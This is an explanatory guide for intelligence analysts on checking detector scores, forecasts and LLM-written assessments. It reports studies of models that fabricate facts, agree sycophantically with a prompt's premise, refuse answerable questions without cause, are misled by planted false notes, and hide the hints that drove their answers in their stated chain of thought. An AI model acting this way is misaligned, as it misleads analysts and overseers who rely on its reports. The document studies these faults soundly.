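SKYNET's developers first built a simpler detector, which seemed tolerable in early trials, with error rates of 10 to 20 per cent. It did "much worse" when they compared the couriers' phones with a more realistic group, phones that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, because the couriers had been easier to distinguish from the original comparison group.

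A detector can also become less accurate when conditions change after a test. The US Army corps that compared soldiers with Maven found that the software's success in identifying tanks fell by more than half in snow. A new camera, a different season or a repainted vehicle can have a similar effect, and an adversary may change a vehicle's appearance on purpose. An overall test score doesn't show these differences, so an analyst looking at a winter image needs the score for winter images.

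The labels in the test may be wrong too. To score a detector, someone must first decide which test images show a launcher. Companies can pay many casual workers to label holiday photographs, but cleared staff must label classified data, mostly by hand, according to *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. If those staff mistook a good decoy for a launcher, the test counts the software as correct when it makes the same mistake. SKYNET's test could have counted a correct detection as an error, because the team assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to an innocent person. If the software had flagged a real courier in that sample, the test would have recorded a false alarm.

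After a system is deployed, an agency may never learn whether a detection was correct. A doctor who reads a scan often gets a biopsy result, but a vehicle under a camouflage net may drive away before anyone identifies it. Agencies also tend to follow up on items that trigger alerts and ignore the rest. They can then get a fair estimate of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) but learn almost nothing about recall (the share of real targets that the system finds).

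Some questions have no suitable test. Ellison (2026) notes in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, a guide for all-source analysts that has not been peer reviewed, that many intelligence questions concern events that are unprecedented or effectively unique to one time and place. There may be too little data to build a model of such events, and therefore too little to check one.

### Calibration and the Brier score

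A detection is either right or wrong about something that already exists, but a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. Analysts therefore check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is overconfident if events given a 90 per cent chance happen only 70 per cent of the time, and underconfident if events given a 70 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time.

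A good forecaster must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In one of its AI tournaments, Metaculus, a forecasting website, found that 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions ended in "no". Someone who gave every question a 20 per cent chance of "yes" would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely than others.

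The Brier score measures both together. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose an analyst gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance, a postponed election 20 per cent and a coup 10 per cent. The ceasefire happens and the other two don't:

- ceasefire: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
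- election: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04
- coup: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

The average is 0.14 ÷ 3, or about 0.047. If the coup had also happened, its term would have been 0.81 and the score about 0.31. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Metaculus forecaster who always says 20 per cent would score 0.16, so a system with a reported score of 0.15 on those questions is only slightly better than giving the same forecast every time.

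Brier scores are less reliable for rare events, because a single event can decide whether a model looks better or worse than a forecaster who never warns of anything. Suppose one country in 100 has a coup each year. A forecaster who gives every country a zero chance scores 0.01, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0. A model that gives five countries a 30 per cent chance each and the rest zero scores 0.0085 if the coup happens in one of the five, and 0.0145 if it happens elsewhere.

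The same shortage makes calibration hard to check. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of fifty events a 2 per cent chance, there is still more than a one in three chance that none of them will happen. An agency can gather more cases by pooling them from different decades and continents, but then it has to assume that coups in the 1970s had much the same causes as coups now. Wars, coups and surprise attacks are the events analysts most want warning of, and forecasts of them have the fewest past cases to be checked against.

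### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

American forces in Afghanistan tried out a warning model that estimated the risk of attacks on district and provincial centres. *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article by Colonel Thomas Spahr in Parameters, the US Army War College's journal, describes the system. A small team developed it from 2019, as the United States withdrew troops and lost sources of intelligence with them. Conditions suited the model unusually well, because the Taliban attacked often enough to supply a long record.

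Its inputs were mostly open or commercial: records of earlier attacks, news and social media, weather, important dates, and satellite imagery of places where insurgents had gathered before. Some of the patterns were simple. Attacks were more likely when it was dry, when the temperature was above 4°C and when there was little moonlight.

Spahr reports that by October 2020, attacks followed about 70 per cent of the model's strongest warnings, those that gave an attack a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. He considers the model comparable in accuracy to human analysts and much faster. In his account, analysts used the warnings to decide where to look more closely, and people still judged whether an attack was coming.

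The 70 per cent figure is a precision, as defined above, so it does not measure how many attacks came without a warning. It also suggests overconfidence, since well-calibrated warnings of 80 to 90 per cent should come true 80 to 90 per cent of the time. And in a district that the Taliban attacked most weeks, a forecaster with no model could have done well by predicting another attack.

Acting on a warning can also make it look wrong. If analysts pass on an alert, the garrison reinforces and the Taliban call off the attack, the alert is recorded as a false alarm even though it helped prevent an attack. Analysts who track accuracy therefore need to record what people did in response to each alert. The system went out of use when the coalition left in August 2021, so there is no long run of results to settle these doubts.

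### How accurate are human forecasts?

Analysts need to compare the accuracy of a machine forecast with what they would have achieved without it. Most agencies can't make this comparison because they don't systematically track the accuracy of their own forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

Canada is the main exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division later established what had happened.

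The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always quoting the overall frequency of events. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. When they said 75 per cent, 90 would have been closer to the truth, and when they said 25 per cent, they should have said about 10. Applying a simple table of such corrections to their forecasts removed nearly two-thirds of the calibration error. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the table without first studying their own forecasts.

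The analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts were fairly safe, such as the judgement that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. The main results also leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because the wording was too vague to tell whether the event had occurred. Counting these as partly right or unknown raised the average score only to 0.090. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found the same combination of good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely".

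The American evidence is less clear. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the US intelligence community's internal prediction market, where staff bet on events, with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely contained numbers, so analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* argues that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions, so they may not have measured the reports at all. The analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

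### How accurate are AI forecasters?

Language models were poor forecasters until recently. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices and counts of conflict events, and from public prediction platforms.

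By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, which need more judgement about one-off events.

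The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of questions they never saw. *The copier line* notes that their result on the platform questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in the spring when superforecasters still led, adds that some models copy a market's current price if they can see it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but the objection is important for intelligence work because no public market exists for most of an analyst's questions.

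Contests on new questions avoid the problem of the old human baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months.

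Metaculus runs a tournament that pits AI systems against ten forecasters chosen for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that these professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time, so the result is a draw. In the individual rankings, people still took the first four places.

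Using several models at once, as Pfaff recommends, doesn't help if most of the added models are worse than the ones already in use. In the same tournament, a team made up of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

The best AI systems are about as good as the best people at forecasting short-term public questions with clear answers, so it would be out of date to dismiss a machine's forecast because people forecast better. But much intelligence work involves other kinds of questions. Officials often want to know what will happen if they impose sanctions or move a fleet, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Of the judgements that Mandel and Barnes collected, 15 per cent were conditional forecasts and another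 25 per cent were explanations of events, which these contests don't score. None of the contests tested analysts working with classified reporting.

Analysts should also ask whether a developer tested a forecasting system on past events or on events that had not yet happened. Developers can give a model only the information available on some earlier date and ask it to predict what came next. This takes little time or money, but if the model's training text included the outcome, the model may be reproducing it instead of forecasting. A record of forecasts made before the event is much better evidence of forecasting ability.

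### Questions to ask about a score

An analyst won't get answers to all of these questions. If she gets few or none, she can still use a score to decide where to look, but she has no basis for quoting it as a probability.

1. What does the number measure? Travelling like a courier is different from being one.
2. How common is the thing in the place and period I am examining, and how common was it in the test?
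3. What are the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold now in use, and who chose that threshold?
4. How many real cases did the test include? Seven is too few to trust a percentage.
5. Who decided what the right answers were, and how could they know?
6. Did the developers keep every test case, including the harmless ones, out of the training data?
7. What has changed since the test, such as the sensor, the season or the adversary's habits?
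8. Has anyone looked for cases that raised no alert?
9. If it is a forecast, how often have earlier forecasts of this size come true, and does the system beat someone who only quotes the base rate?
10. Did the reviewer, or the second source that seems to confirm the alert, reach that view without seeing the machine's answer?

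## How can an analyst check an assessment written by a language model?

A language model's two-page draft may contain forty claims, while a detection or a forecast makes only one. Some of the draft's claims concern what a source reported, others what the reporting means or how likely an event is. Nobody can give such a text a single error rate, because the share of wrong claims changes with the subject, the sources and the question.

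Even a low error rate per claim leaves errors in many drafts. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, only about 13 per cent of forty-claim drafts will be free of errors (0.95 to the power of 40). At 99 per cent per claim, 67 per cent will be. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads one report may repeat the mistake in several sentences. More drafts will therefore be free of errors than this calculation suggests, but the rest will contain more errors on average. Errors also differ in importance. Getting a colonel's rank wrong may not matter, but one wrong date can reverse the conclusion.

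A detector gives some of its guesses a lower score, but a language model can write a false sentence as confidently as a true one. The analyst then loses a clue she has with human drafts, where vague wording often shows that the writer doesn't know the subject. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can also fabricate justifications. An invented justification does extra damage because a careful reader who asks why a claim is true will find what seems to be an answer.

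### Five faults to look for

In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) measured some common faults in language models' answers, using material similar to what an analyst reads. They collected 415 public reports on subjects such as armed conflict, sanctions and cyber threats, and used software to write questions answerable from the reports. They gave six models the relevant passages for 250 questions, and GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (broken) to 3 (excellent). Anyone can download and run these six open-weight models, so an agency could use them on a closed network.

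Llama-3.3-70B had the highest average mark, effectively tied with Mistral-Small-3.2. Even so, GPT-5.4 found flaws, including minor ones, in 28 per cent of its answers to factual questions, 38 per cent of comparisons, 47 per cent of inferences and 70 per cent of answers about risks. The figure for risks is unreliable because such questions make up about 4 per cent of the benchmark, so probably only about ten of the 250. Llama-3.3-70B also dates from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 may make far fewer mistakes. The order of the results is more useful than the percentages because it shows that the model did worst where it had to go beyond what a passage states, which is the job of all-source analysts.

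Suppose the all-source analyst from the launcher example asks a model for a longer draft on whether the missile brigade is preparing a test launch.

The draft may contain an **invented fact or source**. It might list twelve launchers for the brigade when no report contains a count, or cite an imagery report that doesn't exist. The nonexistent report is easy to catch because nobody can find it. The invented number is harder to catch if the model attributes it to a real report on the right garrison. About 9 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's answers got the lowest mark for unsupported facts or figures, even though the model was given the right passages.

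A quick look at the endnotes won't catch a **misread source**. In the intercept, an officer asks whether the exercise is still going ahead, and the draft cites him as confirming that it is. The source exists and concerns the exercise, so only someone who reads it will notice the error. Solopova and colleagues gave 7 per cent of the answers the lowest mark for being incorrect or incomplete, but did not separate misreadings from gaps.

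If a draft has an **omitted report**, the analyst has nothing on the page to check. For example, the draft might not mention a note from last week that the brigade's launch crews had gone on leave. The search that supplies the model with documents may have missed the note, or the model may have received it and left it out. Solopova and colleagues tested the search stage separately, using a standard keyword search that returned ten passages for each question. On average, those ten included 89 per cent of the passages cited in the reference answer to a factual question, but only 78 per cent for a risk question. The true shortfall could be larger, because the researchers used a similar search to build the reference answers, and a passage that both searches missed isn't counted as missing.

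A model's refusal to answer can also hide evidence. Mistral-Nemo, one of the smaller models, refused to answer 18 per cent of questions on the grounds that it had too little information, and most of those refusals were unjustified. In an assessment, such a refusal could appear as a statement that no intelligence exists on the launch crews, which an official might mistake for a real gap in collection.

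Many drafts contain an **overstated likelihood**. For example, a source calls a launch "possible" and the model writes "likely", which commits the analyst to a probability of at least 55 per cent. The error can also build up over several steps. Suppose the exercise has a 70 per cent chance of taking place, the launcher then has a 70 per cent chance of taking part, and the crew then has a 50 per cent chance of firing a missile. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of a launch, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale. A draft that describes the first two steps as likely can easily describe the launch as likely too. Solopova and colleagues did not count this fault separately.

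The last fault is **agreement with the view in the prompt**, which researchers call sycophancy. If the analyst types "explain why the brigade is preparing a test launch", she will probably get an argument that it is. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models reviewed computer code. The experimenters added remarks, such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, and all eight models were susceptible to them. An analyst who pastes last year's assessment into the prompt supplies a similar remark. She can easily test for the fault by asking again from the opposite premise, for example why the brigade is moving its launcher for repairs. If the second answer is just as firm, the conclusion came from her question.

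### Checking a draft claim by claim

An analyst who approves a draft is as responsible for its sourcing and reasoning as if she had written it. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* takes up a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, who asked how anyone can verify that a model's summaries meet ICD 203, including that readers can trace them to their sources. The staff expect LLMs may become an essential tool for all-source analysts because the models summarise so quickly. The tradecraft standards suggest a five-step procedure.

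1. Split the draft into claims. "The brigade moved a launcher to the garrison on Tuesday for an exercise" contains at least four: that the vehicle is a launcher, that it belongs to the brigade, that it arrived on Tuesday and that an exercise is the reason.
2. Trace each claim to its original source, and read the text around the cited passage as well. If the claim is a conclusion, find the facts it depends on and ask whether they are enough.
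3. Search for what the draft leaves out, using search terms that come from the question and not from the draft. A colleague who covers the subject may know of a report that no search has returned.
4. Test rival explanations. For each one, ask what evidence it would produce and whether anyone has looked for it.
5. Record what changed, and why.

Applied to the brigade draft, the record might begin like this:

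| Claim in the draft | What the analyst found | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade has twelve launchers | The cited image shows one vehicle under a net | Deleted |
| An officer confirmed the exercise | He asked whether it was still going ahead | Reworded |
| The launch crews are at the garrison | An older report places them there; a newer one has them on leave | Both cited, conflict stated |
| A test launch is likely | Three uncertain steps, about 25 per cent together | Changed to "unlikely" |

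This is the core of a provenance record, which traces each claim to the sources, models, prompts and people that produced it. A full record also includes the model's name and version, the prompt, the original draft and the list of documents the search returned. With that list, a later reviewer can work out whether the search missed the report about the crews or the model ignored it. The agency has to save the original draft because it may be impossible to reproduce. As Liu and Gao note, companies change models behind the same access point, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

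Software can collect much of this automatically. The system that Solopova and colleagues built stores the section title, page number and exact position of every passage, so a link could take a checker straight to it. The analyst still has to record her own decisions, as the logs that Pfaff proposes would require.

### What checking costs

Checking forty claims at four minutes each takes 160 minutes. An analyst with less time might check ten at random, which takes 40 minutes. If two of the forty claims are wrong, there is about a 56 per cent chance (30/40 × 29/39) that both are among the thirty she doesn't check, and she will find no errors.

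| Claims checked | Minutes | Chance of missing both errors | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 56% | 6% |
| 20 | 80 | 24% | 24% |
| 30 | 120 | 6% | 56% |
| 40 | 160 | 0% | 100% |

The table assumes that she recognises every error she looks at, which is generous.

Random checks are a good way to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes across many drafts. To check a single assessment, an analyst should start with the claims that would change its conclusion if they were wrong. If the main judgement depends on eight claims, she can check those in 32 minutes and then sample the rest. But she needs to know the subject to pick the right eight, and a busy analyst is most tempted to rely on a model when she doesn't know the subject.

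Checking a model's draft can take longer than writing the assessment from scratch. Suppose an analyst could research and write it herself in 180 minutes. With the draft, she spends 160 minutes checking 40 claims at four minutes each, 30 searching for omissions and 20 making corrections, for a total of 210. If links to the exact passages cut the time per claim to a minute and a half, the total falls to 110 minutes and the draft saves her 70.

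How much time a model saves an analyst depends mostly on whether she would have had to read the sources anyway. It can save a lot on a weekly update in which three facts have changed, or on a shorter version of a paper she already knows. On an unfamiliar subject with conflicting reports, reading is most of the work, and she can't check the draft without doing it. She also learns less from checking a draft than from choosing the evidence herself, and may struggle when an official asks a question the draft doesn't cover.

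In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of the Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) recommend a plan to counter the loss of analysts' skills, which could include special training datasets. They also advise the department to take account of analysts' "tool fatigue" and favour software that fits into existing work. They suggest that analysts learn a system's failure modes in advance, which would make checking faster. An analyst who knows that a model handles dates well and negations badly can spend her limited time on the negations. The study examines the risks of a notional AI system, so it does not measure how much time this would save.

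### Can a model run the structured techniques itself?

In Heuer's "analysis of competing hypotheses" (ACH), the analyst marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the brigade's case, the request for fuel fits a test launch, an exercise and a trip to a repair depot equally well, so it can't help her choose. The report that the launch crews are on leave fits the repair depot and counts against the other two.

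The method is tedious by hand, and a model can fill in the table in seconds. But a table with four hypotheses and ten items of evidence has forty cells, and each cell is a claim. If the analyst has to check them all, she will again need 160 minutes.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such techniques improve the hypotheses that models propose. The researchers gave 15 models 988 cases from fields including medicine, finance, computer failures and accident investigation, with the experts' conclusions removed. Each model proposed hypotheses first without the techniques, then with a library of 12 adapted from an intelligence textbook that Heuer co-wrote. Another model compared the results in pairs, and these comparisons gave each competitor a chess-style rating.

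The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest, by nearly 60. These changes are sizeable, given that the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Across all 15 models, a model's strength had almost no relation to how much the techniques helped or hurt it. One way they did harm was by narrowing the list of hypotheses ("candidate compression"), which ACH is meant to broaden.

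The experiment can't show whether ACH by itself helps, because the models chose which of the 12 techniques to use. The cases also contained no adversary who might have planted evidence. The results still give an agency reason to test a technique with the model it plans to use, since a technique that helps one model may make another worse.

Checklists carry a similar risk. In a trial before their main study, Liu and Gao asked a DeepSeek model to judge 30 pairs of code samples, each pair consisting of a version with a security flaw and a repaired one. The model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without a checklist, but in only five or six with one, because it more often called the code safe after working through every point. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but an analyst should be wary of a draft that comes with a completed tradecraft checklist.

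Models look more useful for proposing hypotheses than for deciding between them. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, the hypotheses that the three best models produced without any techniques ranked above those drawn from the experts' documents. Software extracted the experts' hypotheses, so the experts may have had better ones. The judge was also a model, but human experts who assessed 1,500 of the comparisons arrived at nearly the same overall ranking of competitors. An analyst could therefore reasonably ask a model what else might explain a vehicle under a net, and then judge the evidence for each answer herself.

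### Can one model check another?

If a second model could do the tracing, it would save most of the 160 minutes. Solopova and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's marks for question-and-answer pairs with those of three human analysts. The model gave exactly the same mark as the three analysts in 80, 63 and 75 per cent of cases respectively, about as often as the analysts agreed with one another.

This agreement is limited evidence that the model checks well, because most items deserved the top mark and a checker that gave everything full marks would also have agreed with the analysts much of the time. After the researchers corrected for chance, even the human analysts agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts were the paper's authors and their colleagues. To rely on a second model to check a draft, an analyst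 needs to know what share of wrong claims it catches, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

Liu and Gao's main study, from October 2026, comes closer to that question, although it concerns computer code. They asked models to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and gave them notes in the style of an automatic analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that the code contained a safety check or that a check was missing. A model could have refuted every false note by reading the code.

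False assurances did the most harm. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven other models did worse by 13 to 19 percentage points. Two models that called most code flawed regardless of the notes were not misled. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. On repaired code, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67 to 79 per cent, because the alarm led it to look in the right place, where it found the check.

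A draft assessment contains many assurances, such as "a second source confirms" or "all citations verified". If a checking model reads the whole draft, it may accept them as the code reviewers did. Telling it to be sceptical may not help much. Liu and Gao's best instruction of that kind looked promising at first but failed on new data. It worked better to verify each note in a separate request and then show the model which ones were false. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

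An analyst can give the checking model one claim and the full text of its source, without the rest of the draft, and ask whether the source supports the claim. The model needs the source because, in research cited by Liu and Gao, models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside information generally failed to correct it and sometimes made it worse.

Even an imperfect checker can save time if it only decides which claims the analyst reads first. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of wrong claims and 10 per cent of right ones. In the forty-claim draft with two errors, it would flag about five claims, which the analyst could check in 21 minutes. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 9 per cent chance of missing both errors, far lower than with ten random checks. If assurances in the draft reduce its detection rate by 19 points, to 51 per cent, that chance rises to 24 per cent. These rates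 are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own by planting known errors in drafts.

The results from code may not fully apply to intelligence assessments. All the code reviewers used models from Chinese companies, most with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and American or British agencies would probably use other models. Code also contains the evidence needed to refute a false note, which an assessment may not. A checking model that sees only one claim and one source can't discover that another report contradicts both, so searching for omissions remains a separate job.

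### Tests on intelligence work

The most realistic public test came from Microsoft's threat analysts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) followed the three stages of the team's work: deciding which articles on cyberattacks deserve attention, finding further sources, and drafting a report. The analysts said a single incident typically takes several hours to analyse. The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on cyber threats, all well behind the current leaders.

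In the first stage, the models sorted 488 articles that experts had already sorted. They had strong recall but low precision, so they kept many articles that the experts had rejected. In the drafts, they wrote coherent accounts of how an attack had happened but struggled to identify the attackers' techniques, which a defender would act on, and to match them to the standard catalogue that defenders use.

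Chen and colleagues also found a problem with how developers score summaries. Common automatic measures count how many words a summary shares with a reference text. In a pilot test, a sparse summary scored higher than a detailed one that the analysts preferred. An agency should therefore ask a vendor who scored its summaries and what they compared them with.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes work at an earlier stage, a pilot in which image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force and an AI system took the same test on doctrine. The researchers also measured the mental workload of writing target reports by hand, as a baseline for later trials with AI. They present the results as descriptive only, and a doctrine test does not measure whether the system can describe a photograph correctly.

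In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into one system that officials can question directly, automating strategic analysis that people do now. Their evidence includes a test of what the AI adds (an "uplift study"), which they describe as preliminary. They focus on questions with a definite answer that someone could in principle look up, such as where a launcher is parked. A system could do very well on such questions and still be bad at judging intentions.

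*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of published research, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. It counts intelligence as verified only if readers can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has looked for errors and hostile content. None of the papers it covers shows an LLM system fully meeting that standard. Agencies may have run better tests in secret, but no published result would justify using a draft without checking it.

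## What can an explanation of a machine's output tell the analyst?

ICD 203 requires analysts to show their reasoning and describe the quality of their methods. Britain's equivalent, the Common Analytical Standards, requires analysis to be clear, rigorous and auditable. An analyst can meet such rules when a colleague has interpreted a photograph, because she can ask him why he thinks the vehicle is a launcher. A detector gives her a box around the vehicle, a label and a confidence score, such as 0.87. It computes the score through a long chain of arithmetic on the pixels, in which no single number stands for a wheel or a missile tube.

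Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined this conflict in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute. They warn that a model's output may combine sources of very different reliability, and that the uncertainty grows when one model works on another's output. The draft about the missile brigade might depend on a summary of a machine translation of a machine transcript. If one of the programs turned an officer's question about the exercise into a statement, an analyst who sees only the draft can't tell which one did.

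However, the standards apply to the argument in the assessment, not to how every instrument works. An imagery analyst does not have to explain the satellite's optics, but she needs good grounds for relying on the picture. Similarly, an explanation of how a machine reached its output is only one possible ground for relying on that output.

### Too complex, too secret or too classified

Some models are too complex for anyone to follow, including the engineers who built them, so giving the analyst the code and every value the model has learned wouldn't help. She could instead use a simpler model, such as a short list of weighted indicators, or a method that describes part of what the complex model did. Hughes and colleagues advise that an opaque model may add unnecessary risk when an explainable method can fully answer the question.

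In other cases the vendor could answer the analyst's question but keeps the answer secret. The Just Security opinion article *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that intelligence staff must understand a product's training data, biases and ways of failing, while companies want to protect this information from competitors. No explanation tool will reveal which photographs a vendor used for training. The remedy is for the agency to sign a contract, before it depends on the product, that gives the agency's testers access and requires the company to describe the data and announce changes to the model.

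An agency may also hold the information at a classification level the analyst isn't cleared for. Its engineers may have trained the detector on pictures from a satellite programme she knows nothing about. A cleared colleague can examine the training set and give her a statement she is allowed to read, for example that it contains forty launchers under nets and none in snow. Agencies already do something similar when they describe a human source's access without naming the source. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023), a review of published research, treats explainability and classification as parts of two separate sets of ethical problems.

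One system can be opaque for all these reasons, and one reason may rule out the remedy for another. Showing the analyst the training images most like her vehicle would help with complexity, but it could expose the secret satellite. When she can't get an answer, she should find out whether the company knows it, a cleared colleague does or nobody does, because that determines whom to ask.

### What the common explanations contain

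**Feature attribution** divides a score among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a warning model gives a district a 60 per cent chance of an attack this week, compared with an average of 10 per cent for all districts. SHAP, a widely used method, measures how far each input moves the estimate from 10 towards 60. The result depends on which input it adds first, so it calculates the effect for every order and takes the average. With two inputs, the sum might look like this:

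| Order of adding inputs | Effect of recent attacks | Effect of dark nights |
|---|---|---|
| Recent attacks first | +20 (from 10 to 30) | +30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Dark nights first | +40 (from 20 to 60) | +10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | +30 | +20 |

LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the score responds and fits a simple formula to the responses.

Either method can help an analyst see what a score depends on. For the phone that probably belonged to the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan, an attribution might have shown that travel accounted for most of the score. An analyst could then have asked whether a reporter would travel the same way.

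An attribution describes only the model's behavior. If it gives dark nights 20 points, the model's estimate rises on dark nights. That doesn't establish that darkness causes attacks or that the record of past attacks is accurate. Averages also hide the effect of inputs in combination. In the table, each input alone adds only 10 or 20 points, but together they add 50. If two inputs nearly always occur together, such as summer and dry weather, a model could use either to much the same effect, so the division of credit between them means little.

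For a photograph, software can produce **highlighted image regions**, often called a saliency map. A simple method is to cover a small patch of the picture, record how much the score falls, and repeat this for every patch. If covering the vehicle's cab cuts the score from 0.87 to 0.30 and covering the shed cuts it only to 0.86, the cab mattered far more than the shed. The map doesn't show which feature of the cab mattered, and a crane may have the same cab.

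CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes in a discussion of game-playing AI that users find saliency maps intuitive. An analyst should still be wary of treating colour on the vehicle as confirmation, because a detector that has mistaken a crane for a launcher would probably produce it too. She learns more from a map that highlights the shed or the snow, since it suggests that the score depends on the background. Engineers can test the mapping method by scrambling the values the model has learned and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it reflects outlines in the photograph and not the model's calculation.

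A system can also display **similar past cases**, such as the five training images that the model represents most like the new one. This suits analysts, who already compare vehicles with photographs of known launchers. But the model may have matched the images because of their lighting or camera angle, and the old images may be mislabelled. Even if the five closest images all show launchers, the evidence is much weaker if twenty of the closest fifty show cranes. The analyst should therefore also ask for the closest examples that are not launchers.

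When a language model cites passages, the analyst can check whether each one supports the sentence attached to it. One government official told Hughes and colleagues that explainability for language models requires accurate citations so that analysts can verify the information. A citation doesn't prove that the model based the sentence on the passage, because software can write a claim first and search for support afterwards. It also doesn't reveal reports that contradict the sentence.

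### Does a model's written reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a text that researchers call a chain of thought. These steps may not be what produced the answer, even though they look like the reasoning that the tradecraft standards demand. For example, an analyst might read that the fuel request suggests movement, that movement before an exercise is normal, and that the launcher has therefore probably deployed, although the model may have reached that conclusion another way.

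Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which the researchers pick at random. They look at the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option. By the usual measure, reasoning that never mentions the professor is unfaithful, because it leaves out what changed the answer.

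Models often fail this test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several studies in which models followed hints without mentioning them, and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) calls the problem a "now-established concern". Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that used 445 logic puzzles, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. An analyst who saw the model acknowledge a harmful hint might wrongly assume that it also acknowledges the other hints it follows.

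*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint in a final check even when the hint had no effect on the reasoning, so searching the text for the hint can mislead. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest ones.

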